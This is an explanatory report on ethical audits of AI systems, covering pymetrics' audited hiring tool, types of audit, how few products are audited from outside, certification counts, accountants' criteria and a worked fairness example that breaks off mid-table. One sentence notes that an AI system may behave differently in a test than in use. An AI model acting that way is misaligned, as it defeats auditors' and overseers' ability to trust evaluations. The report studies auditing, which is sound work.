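# Ethical Audits of AI Systems: Why They Are Rare, What They Can Check and What Makes a System Auditable

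## What an ethical audit of an AI system is

An ethical audit of an AI system checks the system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated moral principles such as fairness, privacy or transparency. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. Academics, accounting firms and specialist startups offer such audits for systems that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help doctors diagnose patients. The practice borrows from financial auditing and from the field experiments that social scientists use to measure discrimination. Researchers adapted these methods to AI mainly between 2014 and 2021.

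In one well-documented case, the startup Pymetrics sold employers a service that used machine learning to recommend job candidates. The company advertised that it removed bias from its models before using them, and in the summer of 2020 the computer scientist Christo Wilson and his team at Northeastern University examined that claim. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the team's own account, Pymetrics tested each new model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it until it passed. The rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection, treats a selection method as suspect when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If a model recommends 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the model fails.

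Any audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and an intended reader, and in the pymetrics audit each was unusually definite. The subject was the screening service's source code, which was also the main evidence. The criterion was the four-fifths rule, applied as pymetrics' documentation described. The only possible conclusions were that the code carried out the documented procedure or that it did not. The intended readers were employers and the public, who otherwise had only the company's word. Readers matter because an audit changes nothing by itself. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as a source of information that regulators, customers or citizens' groups must then understand and use.

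None of this settles whether the tool is ethical in the ordinary sense. Code that applies the four-fifths rule faithfully could still rank people on traits that have nothing to do with the job. Its average results could also hide a problem. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, a trade-press article, reports Stanford research on 4 million job applications, which found that a tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still screen out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. An outsider has to replace "is it ethical?" with a narrower question, and what the audit can show depends heavily on who chooses that question. At pymetrics, the question came from the company's own documentation.

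### From principles to practice

In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) named this kind of work "ethics-based auditing" and defined it as a structured process that checks an entity's behaviour "for consistency with relevant principles or norms". A longer article, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* by Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), specified that the entity may be a person, a department or a technical system. They preferred "ethics-based" to "ethical" because they did not mean an audit conducted ethically or the ethical use of AI by auditors.

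An ethics-based audit concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law, so a legal hiring tool can fail one. The organisation, not the auditor, chooses the ethical principles, which may be its own or a published set. The auditor reports how far the organisation's conduct matches them.

More than 75 governments, companies and other bodies had published ethical guidelines for AI, and most converged on five ideas: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just, and make systems explicable. Principles this general leave most practical questions open. Software developers told interviewers that ethics mattered to them but seemed remote from their daily work, and a company could endorse fairness without saying which of several incompatible definitions it meant. Mökander and colleagues describe how this vagueness allows "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever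 principles fit what it already does, and "bluewashing", in which it makes unsupported claims to look more ethical than it is.

In an ethical audit, an organisation states which principles it accepts and turns them into checkable criteria. It records its design decisions as it makes them. An auditor outside the product's chain of command compares those records and the system's behaviour with the criteria. The developers then use the findings to change the design. This step links auditing to pro-ethical design, the practice of designing a product so that it supports ethical conduct. Mökander and Floridi wanted the cycle to run continuously, because a system that updates its own decision rules can drift from its approved version.

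The obvious weakness is that a company writing its own principles can write easy ones. Mökander and colleagues accept this, and say that auditing leads to good outcomes only when combined with justifiable values and sincere intentions, and is not morally good in itself. They answer that a company that has to state its principles publicly exposes itself to more scrutiny than one that keeps them vague. This claim is modest, and easier to defend than the promise that an audit will make a system ethical.

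### What the auditor examines

An auditor can begin with the system's purpose. Mökander and Floridi call this a functionality audit, which examines the rationale behind a system's decisions. Some complaints about AI make sense only at this level. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, drew public anger in 2020 because it had scraped billions of photographs from social media without consent, and better accuracy would not have answered that objection. Mökander (2023) recounts the case in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field.

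A code audit, like the one at pymetrics, examines the software. It can determine precisely whether a program follows a given rule, but the code of a machine learning system is often the wrong place to look for unfairness. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Auditing Algorithms* that nobody should expect to find a line telling the program to discriminate by race. Harmful behaviour can arise from an algorithm and its data together. According to Mökander's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Amazon's recruiting tool, since scrapped, had learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing words associated with women.

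An impact audit measures a system's effects without examining how the system works. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify photographs of people by gender, and found them significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. They didn't need access to the code. However, an auditor who works this way may find a disparity without being able to say what caused it.

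Process audits can look for the cause because they examine how the organisation trains its staff, assembles data, tests models and monitors them after release. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an independent auditor to assess whether its use of AI in drug development matched its published ethical principles. However, a company can follow careful procedures and still release a harmful system. Some developers of the most capable general-purpose models have explicitly limited reviews to procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review does not cover whether the safeguards work. Mökander concludes that an effective audit needs both tests of the system's outputs and a review of the organisation's processes.

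### Who does the examining

In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself. Independence still matters, and Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word when a product team checks its own product. Internal auditors can see code and confidential data that outsiders may never get. But outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), partly because companies rarely share the results.

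A company can also commission an outside auditor, and Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all sell such services. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off in which an internal auditor may have a conflict of interest and a third party may lack critical information. A commissioned auditor can have some of both problems, because the client controls access and often pays the fee. Pymetrics cooperated openly with academics from Northeastern on an audit, and let them read source code that they could hardly have seen otherwise. The company also helped write the paper on the audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, which has four authors from Northeastern and four from pymetrics.

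Regulators also sometimes audit companies with their consent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools this way and made almost 300 recommendations. ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted all of them at least in part. These were legal audits because the criteria came from data protection law, but an ethical audit would make many of the same demands, such as that companies treat applicants' information fairly, collect as little of it as possible and explain what the AI does with it.

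Other investigators ask nobody's permission. Sandvig and colleagues expected audits of online platforms to be oppositional by nature, and they worked out how a researcher might proceed without the company's help:

- collect ordinary users' own records of what the platform showed them;
- send the platform automated queries and save the answers;
- create false accounts, run by software, that differ in one characteristic such as apparent income;
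- recruit a large number of people to carry out set tasks and hand over the results.

In 2014 some researchers favoured recruiting people to do the testing, because software that queried a site or posed as a user might breach the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whereas a paid human doing the same thing probably would not. Outside auditors of this kind are independent of the company but usually see only the system's outputs, which limits what they can conclude. Mökander observes that collaborative audits aim to provide assurance and adversarial ones to expose harm, so two honest auditors may look for different things in the same product.

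### Neighbouring practices

People often use "audit" for work that lacks one of its parts. A model evaluation measures how a model performs, and anyone can do it for any reason. Pymetrics was evaluating its models when it compared selection rates and retrained them, while Wilson's team was auditing when it checked from outside whether the company's procedure matched the company's description. Researchers often confuse the two. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on system integration audits in AI, found that most of the audits lacked an independent outside auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals. It concluded that they resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

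An impact assessment is a judgement about how a system may affect people, which an organisation typically bases on the system's design and intended purpose. In the French data protection authority's privacy impact assessment, for example, organisations describe the context in which they process data and analyse how well their procedures fit basic ethical principles. Auditors may then check that the assessment exists and is sound. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* lists privacy risk assessments among the practices the ICO expects from recruiters and AI providers.

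In red-teaming, invited testers try to make a system misbehave or to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, provided for outsiders to stress-test the company's safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no commitment in the framework to an audit of whether the company follows it. Red-teaming can find flaws, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers could not break through with the time and tools they had.

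In certification, an outside body formally states that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. An audit can provide the basis for that statement, but it can also end in a private report with no pass or fail result. Aviation has a mature certification system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points out that, under the US aviation regulator's regime, third-party auditors must complete training in the aerospace industry's quality-management standard.

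### Where the idea came from

Some of the confusion over the word "audit" comes from financial accounting. The modern financial audit dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, called the audit a "ritual of verification" whose primary function is to produce comfort.

Social scientists used "audit" to mean a field test for discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these tests to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document racial discrimination when no civil rights statute protected its victims. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests that sent people to look for homes and compared how sellers and landlords treated them. Later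 researchers sent written applications instead of people. Between July 2001 and January 2002 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Half of the applicants had names common among Black Americans and half had white-sounding names. Applicants with names common among Black Americans needed to send about 15 résumés to get one callback, while those with white-sounding names needed to send about 10, as NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* (2003) reported. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, they could attribute the gap to the names.

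In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method on internet platforms. Their precedent was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran and had quietly arranged to favour its own flights. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues also recognised that auditing a search engine would target one company, which could fight back, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. Over the following years researchers ran similar tests on advertising, search and image recognition, and the label spread until, as Vecchione and colleagues complained, almost any empirical study of an algorithm counted as an audit.

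The accountants' version of the ethical audit appeared at about the same time. In April 2020 a large group from universities and companies such as Google and Intel suggested that third-party auditors could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a framework for internal audits that year, while PwC and Deloitte were building their own for clients. Mökander and Floridi supported this movement in February 2021, noting that several approaches already existed but standards had yet to emerge.

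### The constraints named at the outset

Mökander and Floridi acknowledged the idea's limits by listing 16 constraints in four groups. The list already contained, in outline, much of the later argument about ethical audits.

The conceptual constraints concern the criteria an audit applies. People disagree about high-level principles, values conflict, indirect effects are hard to measure, and simplified explanations lose information. Mökander and colleagues found more than six definitions of fairness in the literature, some mutually exclusive. In their view, no technical advance will remove this difficulty. An audit can at most make the choice explicit, so that the organisation has to defend it.

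They thought the technical constraints were more tractable and expected further research to relax or transform them. AI systems can be opaque, audits can expose private data, and software teams change their products faster than a fixed compliance check can follow. A system may also behave differently in a test than in use.

Mökander and colleagues class incentives under economic and social constraints. Audits cost money, and the cost may fall hardest on small companies. Strict demands may discourage innovation, and those who already hold power may shape the audits to suit themselves. AI may even change the norms by which auditors judge it. The audited party can also cheat. As a warning, Mökander and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust emissions during official tests.

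The organisational and institutional group begins with the question of who audits whom, which had no settled answer in 2021. Auditors may also lack the access or information they need. For instance, an auditor without data on applicants' ethnicity cannot tell whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group. In addition, companies sell AI across borders, while the authorities that might compel an audit are mostly national.

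The list came from an analysis of existing frameworks and literature. It does not rank the constraints or estimate how often each one stops a company from commissioning an audit. Two years later, Mökander wrote that researchers had yet to substantiate the claimed limitations or benefits of AI auditing with empirical work.

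## How many AI products have been audited from outside

There is no reliable count of AI products that have had an external ethical audit. In a 2021 survey of AI practitioners, 6% of respondents, or about three people, had used one. Later figures count certificates, firms that sell assurance, or academic papers, so they don't show how many products have been audited.

### What uptake would measure

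Uptake is the number of AI products that outsiders examined against ethical criteria in a given period, divided by the number they could have examined. Even the second number is hard to settle. For example, a bank's spam filter and its loan-approval model both use AI, but hardly anyone wants a fairness audit of the spam filter.

The upper estimate depends on what counts as an audit. A strict count of ethical audits would leave out the ICO's legal audits of recruitment tools. The AstraZeneca audit clearly qualifies. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. The auditor examined how the multinational governs its AI, so the audit adds one company to the count but perhaps no products.

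Certificates are also hard to count. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced that it had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later AWS passed a follow-up audit with no findings. This could count as one company, one certificate, two audits or four products. The audits did not cover the AI applications that AWS's customers build on these services. A count of audited companies would also include pymetrics, even though its audit covered only one of its products.

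Surveys usually count people, who may not know whether a product has been audited. *Responsible AI readiness in a humanitarian and development ecosystem* reports what 83 people in that field said about their organisations. Fifteen (18.1%) said that digital or AI projects went through independent ethics review, 28 said they did not, and 40 (48.2%) did not know. An ethics review is not an external audit, but many people would probably not know the answer to a question about audits either. Counting people can also inflate the total, since five colleagues at one company can all report the same audit.

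*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack external reporting. A count of published audits is therefore a lower bound on the true number, but only if the person counting checks that each one was an external audit, since people use the word "audit" loosely.

### Three people out of 54

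In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) studied why published ethical principles had so little effect on the people who build AI. They shared an online survey on social media and relevant mailing lists, relied on participants to help recruit others (snowball sampling), and received 54 responses. They also interviewed six people in the UK for 20 to 60 minutes each, deliberately choosing them from startups, big technology companies and the public sector. The startup interviewees came through a programme run by Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency where three of the paper's six authors worked.

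When asked directly, 91% of respondents said that designing AI products ethically was very important. The survey also listed nine resources that might help with this, such as codes of conduct, technical toolkits and external ethical audits, and asked which ones respondents had used and which they would find helpful. Only 6% had used external audits, which almost certainly means three people out of 54 (5.6%).

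For every resource on the list, more people wanted it than had it. The share who would find external audits useful was therefore above the 6% who had them, but it was no higher than 30%, the top of the scale on which Morley and colleagues plotted the answers. By comparison, about 20% had a code of conduct and 24% would find one useful, while 13% had used ethical design specifications and 28% would find them useful. Most respondents therefore did not say they would find external audits useful, although nearly all thought ethics very important. Some may not have thought of an audit as a design aid, which is how the question framed it.

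Morley and colleagues say their sample was too small for statistically significant results, and they offer the percentages as a description of the people who answered. Even in a random sample of 54 practitioners, three positive answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 15%. The sample was not random, and people on mailing lists relevant to AI ethics are probably more interested in the subject than the average developer, which would raise the figure. The figure would be too low if some employees had never heard about an audit of their own product.

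The respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. Morley and colleagues found more confusion about the meaning of "AI ethics" in their interviews than they had expected, and they warn that some people may have misunderstood the questions or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Respondents most often said their companies followed the principles of privacy and security (41%), compared with 7% for autonomy and solidarity, so one of the three may well have been thinking of a data protection audit.

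The startup figures are also inconsistent. The description of the sample lists 15 respondents from startups, 6 from small and medium-sized enterprises, 9 from large corporations and 10 from mainly public sector organisations, which leaves 14 of the 54 respondents without a stated employer type. Fifteen is 28% of the full sample and 37.5% of the 40 whose employer type is given, but the discussion of audits gives the startup share as 36%, or about 19 people. This matters a little because Morley and colleagues use the startup share to help explain the low audit figure.

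### The explanation, premise by premise

Morley and colleagues explain the 6% in one sentence and a parenthesis, with hedges such as "potentially" and "likely". Their explanation contains four separate claims:

1. Few practitioners use external ethical audits.
2. The idea of such an audit is relatively new.
3. Without standardised approaches to pro-ethical design, it is unclear what ethical compliance would look like to an auditor.
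4. Startups are less likely to have the resources for an audit, and the sample contained many of them.

This report tries to explain why few AI products are audited from outside, but three people in a small survey are too few to establish that. The right evidence would come from checking a random sample of AI products in a defined sector for outside audits. Confidential access to auditors' client lists would also help, and long lists would weaken the claim that audits are rare. Still, outside audits could be routine only if a great many were undisclosed.

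If newness was the obstacle, uptake should have risen as the idea aged, even where no law or standard changed. The idea was not new in 2021, since the source that Morley and colleagues cite for it dates from 2015. For *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 1,347 British business leaders in seven industries. It found that 62% were familiar with bias audits, compared with 94% for compliance audits and 98% for risk assessments. More than a third were therefore unfamiliar with bias audits, which may still explain some of the low uptake. A better test would be to ask the same companies both whether they know about bias audits and whether they have commissioned one. If most of those that know about them have never commissioned one, something other than unfamiliarity is holding them back.

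The claim about standards has two parts, that clear standards are lacking and that companies avoid audits for this reason. The first part still held four years after the survey, when the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called it unclear which standards AI systems, and the people assuring them, should meet. Several of the 2021 interviewees said they would prefer enforceable standards, and one wanted to act ethically but did not know what that required. But they were talking about design, and none of this shows that companies avoid audits because the criteria are unclear. Evidence for that would be companies that considered an audit and gave this as their reason for declining, or a jump in audits soon after a standard appeared. The audits of pymetrics and AstraZeneca count somewhat against it, because both went ahead without a general standard. The pymetrics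 audit used a rule from employment guidelines, and the AstraZeneca audit used the company's own principles. An audit is therefore possible without a general standard, though the lack of one may make an audit harder to buy or less useful to show to others.

Morley and colleagues offer the remark about startups, unlike the others, as a possible bias in their data. If startups can't afford audits and the sample had too many startups, uptake across the industry would be higher than 6%. But the correction can't be large. Even if no startup respondent had used an audit, the three users would be among the other 39 people, or about 35 if the 36% figure is right, so the rate outside startups would be only 8% or 9%. A larger survey could compare startups with big companies that sell similar products. If the big companies rarely buy audits either, a shortage of money can't be the main reason audits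 are rare.

### Certificates

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 come closest to a worldwide count of outside audits, because accredited certifiers issue them and they can be added up. ISO, the international standards body, published the standard in December 2023. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, so evidence on adoption is thin, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models. BSI (2025), a British standards company, reports that in November 2025 it became the first certifier accredited for the standard by the UK's national accreditation service.

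The ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. It counts only certificates that accredited firms issued and that were valid on 31 December 2025. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from the international body for accreditation, gives a total of more than 3.28 million certificates across all standards, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. It does not give the number for ISO/IEC 42001.

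Companies quote their own figures. In October 2026 the Malaysian technology provider Aventra Group announced that it had joined "fewer than 400 organizations worldwide" with the certificate, in a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026). The release gives no source or date for the number, and a company advertising its place in an "elite tier" has a reason to prefer a small one. Even a correct figure would count organisations whose management of AI had satisfied a certifier, not products that an outsider had tested for fairness. Companies can also have a product audited without seeking the certificate.

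### Firms that sell assurance

The UK government has tried to measure the supply side. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK in 2024. They employed about 12,572 people and produced about £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of economic output. Assurance here is much broader than auditing, and includes advice, training and software tools for testing. The total breaks down as follows:

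| Type of supplier | Estimated firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The largest group is companies that develop AI themselves. The 84 specialists are closest to the usual idea of an outside auditor, but even they may sell only software or advice. DSIT left out universities and charities because they don't provide commercial services, so the figures would not include an academic team like the one that audited pymetrics.

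An earlier government study, from 2023, found only 17 specialist firms. The fivefold increase suggests that investors and founders expect customers, and it fits the idea that ethical auditing was held back partly because it was new. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two studies searched for and classified firms. Neither study counted audits, and 84 small firms could carry out thousands a year or very few.

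In September 2025 the UK government repeated the figure of 524 and also estimated that there were 161 "UK-based assurance firms", presumably using a narrower definition. It described third-party firms as a "relatively small portion" of the market. In 2024 the department thought the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. A year later the government raised the forecast to over £18.8 billion, if barriers to AI adoption came down. *One year on* (2026), a page for a September 2026 event run by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, still used the 2024 figures to describe the market. According to techUK, the sector still had no professional body to set and uphold standards. Such a body could also ask its members how many audits they do.

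### Frontier developers

There are so few frontier AI developers that someone could list every outside assessment of them, but many of those assessments would have little to do with ethical audits of products. The procedural reviews that Anthropic has committed to, for example, examine the company rather than a product. Red-teamers do examine products, but finding that a product resists attack doesn't show whether it treats people fairly. Adding such assessments to the number of audited hiring tools would make the total less meaningful.

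### Papers about audits

Academic papers are the easiest thing to count. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews work on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system works with its users and surroundings, instead of testing the model alone. The review started with 4,259 documents, found by searching six databases in November 2024 and adding papers from the reviewers' own collection. After duplicates were removed and the rest were screened, 58 remained.

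Of the 58 documents in the review, 38 (65.5%, though the paper's discussion gives "over 66%") proposed or conceptualised an audit, which leaves about 20 that applied an existing method. Nearly three quarters of the 58 used an internal approach, so at most about 15 involved an outside auditor. The percentages don't show how much these two groups overlap, and therefore how many documents describe an audit that an outsider actually carried out. There are at least two, because the review includes the audits of pymetrics and AstraZeneca.

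These percentages describe what researchers publish, so they don't show that two thirds of all AI audits exist only on paper. Academics get credit for proposing new methods, while commercial auditors bound by confidentiality agreements can't publish their work. Only three of the 58 documents were industry white papers, and the review notes that its search may under-represent work by industry and community groups. The review also left out audits that looked only at a model, and everything published since late 2024. The number of papers was rising quickly, with the earliest from 2019 and 29.3% of the total from 2024.

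The contents of the papers are better evidence about the 2021 explanation than their number is. Together, the 58 documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, including technical performance, transparency and trust, with an average of seven each. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. If this is typical, two auditors examining the same product for "ethics" could easily check different things, and a company could not know in advance what it would have to do to pass.

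## What counts as ethical compliance

Morley and colleagues attributed the low uptake of audits partly to the lack of a standard approach to "pro-ethical design". The term itself causes confusion because the philosopher who coined it gave it a narrower meaning than they did, so a product can comply in one sense but not the other.

### Speed bumps and speed cameras

Floridi (2015), in *Tolerant Paternalism*, asked how someone in power can protect people from harmful choices and still respect their right to make them. He compared two ways of slowing traffic. A speed bump forces every driver to slow down, including an ambulance driver in an emergency. A speed camera leaves the road unchanged, so drivers, who know the limit and the fine, can still speed if they have a good reason and pay the ticket. Floridi calls the bump ethics by design and the camera pro-ethical design.

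Ethics by design changes people's options by making a course of action easier or harder, or at the extreme by removing it. Pro-ethical design changes only the information people have, and makes them face a question before they go on. Floridi's other example is organ donation. Under mandated choice, people who renew a driving licence must first say whether they want to be donors, and they get the licence either way. They are responsible for the decision because nobody made it for them. Floridi worries that people who are always steered towards the right action lose practice in moral judgement and stop feeling responsible.

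Suppose a hiring tool produces a shortlist with very few women. Under the speed-bump approach, the tool would withhold the list. Under the camera approach, it would show the recruiter the disparity and ask her to revise the list or record her reasons for keeping it. An auditor would check that the first tool's block works. For the second tool, the auditor would check that the warning is accurate, that the recruiter can really choose either way, and that the records show who decided and why.

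Morley and colleagues use "pro-ethical design" to mean designing AI products ethically in general. They asked people about the benefits of developing AI products ethically and reported the answers as perceived benefits of pro-ethical design. One of their examples of reducing discrimination is leaving race out of the training data. This changes the system and gives its users nothing to decide, so it is closer to a speed bump than a speed camera. They knew the stricter meaning. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) had explained it, with the speed camera example, in a footnote to *From What to How*, and Floridi is an author of both papers.

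The difference matters when an auditor checks a product for pro-ethical design. The tool that withholds the shortlist could pass in the loose sense but fail in Floridi's, because it leaves the recruiter no choice. The tool that warns her could pass in Floridi's sense even if recruiters ignored every warning and kept hiring almost no women.

### From a principle to a test

Neither meaning gives the auditor anything to measure. To get from a principle to a finding, someone has to take several steps. For a hiring tool they might be these:

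1. Principle: the tool should be just.
2. Interpretation: no group of applicants should have a much lower chance of selection than another.
3. Measure: the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group.
4. Threshold: the ratio should be at least 0.8.
5. Evidence: records of who applied, who was selected and which group each person belonged to.

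Each step involves a choice that the previous step does not determine. Someone who cares just as much about justice might take it to mean that qualified applicants should have the same chance whatever their group. The auditor would then measure the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the tool rejects, and would also need evidence of who was qualified.

Digital Catapult, the innovation agency that took part in the 2021 survey, built a framework that covers some of these steps. *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) describes its four levels: five principles, seven interpretations of them, questions for developers based on those interpretations, and practical tools such as software for finding bias in data. Under justice, for instance, developers consider whether they have a process for finding out if the product could harm people's rights and liberties. The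 questions are meant to start a discussion and have no thresholds. A company could truthfully say it has such a process, and an auditor could confirm it, without anyone learning whether the product does harm.

*Ethics as a Service* concludes that almost all tools for putting principles into practice are either too flexible or too strict. A tool that is too flexible lets developers choose the definition of fairness that suits them, while one that is too strict makes no allowance for the fact that people may interpret a principle differently. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a review of 93 studies, cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Some compare groups, such as men and women, while others require a system to treat similar individuals similarly.

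The same review suggests that researchers have concentrated on a few principles. More than 80 of the 93 studies discussed justice and fairness, while none discussed sustainability, dignity or solidarity. Fairness may well be the most urgent problem, but it is also one of the easier principles to express as a number. It's hard to say what an auditor would measure to check whether a chatbot respects someone's dignity.

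### What accountants require of a criterion

Accountants had to deal with vague criteria long before AI ethics, because clients ask them to examine things such as greenhouse gas emissions and anti-bribery procedures. They work under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable, which involves five tests. The claim "the system is fair" does badly on all of them:

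| Test | What suitable criteria do | Applied to "the system is fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Help the report's intended readers make decisions | An employer may want to know whether the tool disadvantages women, and a rejected applicant whether it misjudged her. "Fair" tells neither of them. |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | The claim leaves open whether age, disability or the relevance of the tool's tests to the job should count. |
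| Reliability | Let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | One auditor may compare selection rates and another error rates, and they may reach opposite conclusions. |
| Neutrality | Lead to information that is free from bias | The company can pick whichever definition its product already meets. |
| Understandability | Lead to information that the intended readers can understand | Everyone knows the word, but readers will take it to mean different things. |

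The standard excludes "vague descriptions of expectations". ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, offers a useful check for laws and regulations. The practitioner considers whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. If they could, the rule is probably too vague to use on its own, and the company's management has to write down how it applied the rule and why. A statement such as "the system is fair" would also fail this check.

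An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable must normally refuse to take the job as an assurance engagement. If the problem emerges later, the accountant must consider withdrawing. If they stay, they must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. An auditor who followed these rules honestly would refuse to certify an AI system as "ethical".

But the rules do not require a general standard. Criteria may come from a law, an expert body or an academic journal, or the parties may write them for a single job. Accountants presume that criteria from laws and from recognised bodies with a transparent process are suitable if they are relevant to readers. Criteria that the parties write themselves need more scrutiny, and are unsuitable if they would lead to a misleading report. The IAASB considers it desirable for the readers or the client to acknowledge that such criteria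 suit the readers' purposes.

An auditor can also examine only the part of a subject that has suitable criteria. The four-fifths rule is a good candidate for such a criterion because two competent auditors with the same records should get the same ratio, and an employer can understand the result. But it is far from complete, since it does not measure whether a hiring tool picks people who can do the job. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor could still report on the ratio alone, but might have to make clear that the report does not cover fairness as a whole. The audit of pymetrics was similarly narrow.

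### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the accountants' approach to AI. In a "criterion audit", an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a published standard. The system must satisfy every criterion. Each criterion is an observable condition, and it must be definite enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. The criteria and at least part of the result must be public. Auditors also need standardised training and accreditation, which were only beginning to appear in 2024.

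The auditor starts by learning how the system works and which of the company's procedures matter to the audit. The company then submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is accurate, for example by watching the company's staff rerun a bias calculation. The published report gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The system then receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

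Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run its own tests and the auditor check them. This saves effort when a company uses dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They also argue that auditors who do the testing themselves may be too close to it to judge its quality, but concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. All six authors work for BABL AI, which has sold audits based on this framework since 2022, and they acknowledge a business interest in the spread of audits.

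As an example, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Eight concern the analysis of disparate impact, a difference in results between groups. Three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistical analysis, but Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because the statistics depend on decisions that an auditor can't judge in isolation. For example, a company has to decide whether "selected" means interviewed or hired before it can calculate a selection rate. Recruiters may also mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, in which case a calculation that treats everyone on the list alike could miss the bias.

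The criterion on impact ratios requires the company to disclose them but sets no minimum, so a tool with a very low ratio could still satisfy it. This can happen because a criterion audit takes its values from a law or standard that someone else wrote. That dependence lets auditors determine whether a company complied, but Lam and colleagues list it among the method's inherent limitations. They also warn that whoever writes the criteria will have to deal with experts' disagreements over how to calculate fairness.

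### One hiring tool and three measures

A small example shows how deep those disagreements are. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 250 are. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

The tool selects 450 people from group A (400 qualified and 50 unqualified) and 275 from group B (200 qualified and 75 unqualified). The selection rates are 45% and 27.5%. The impact ratio is 27.5 divided by 45, or 0.61, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

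An auditor who compared error rates instead would find no disparity. The tool rejects 20% of qualified applicants and selects 10% of unqualified ones in each group, so an applicant's chance of an error depends only on whether they are qualified. But an auditor who looked at the people selected would find another disparity. Of those selected from group A, 89% are qualified, compared with 73% from group B. An employer who noticed this might doubt every recommended candidate from group B, including the 200 who are qualified.

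The developer could try to fix the tool, but each repair has a cost:

| Version of the tool | Selected (A, B) | Impact ratio | Qualified people rejected (A, B) | Unqualified people selected (A, B) | Share of those selected who are qualified (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450, 275 | 0.61 | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 89%, 73% |
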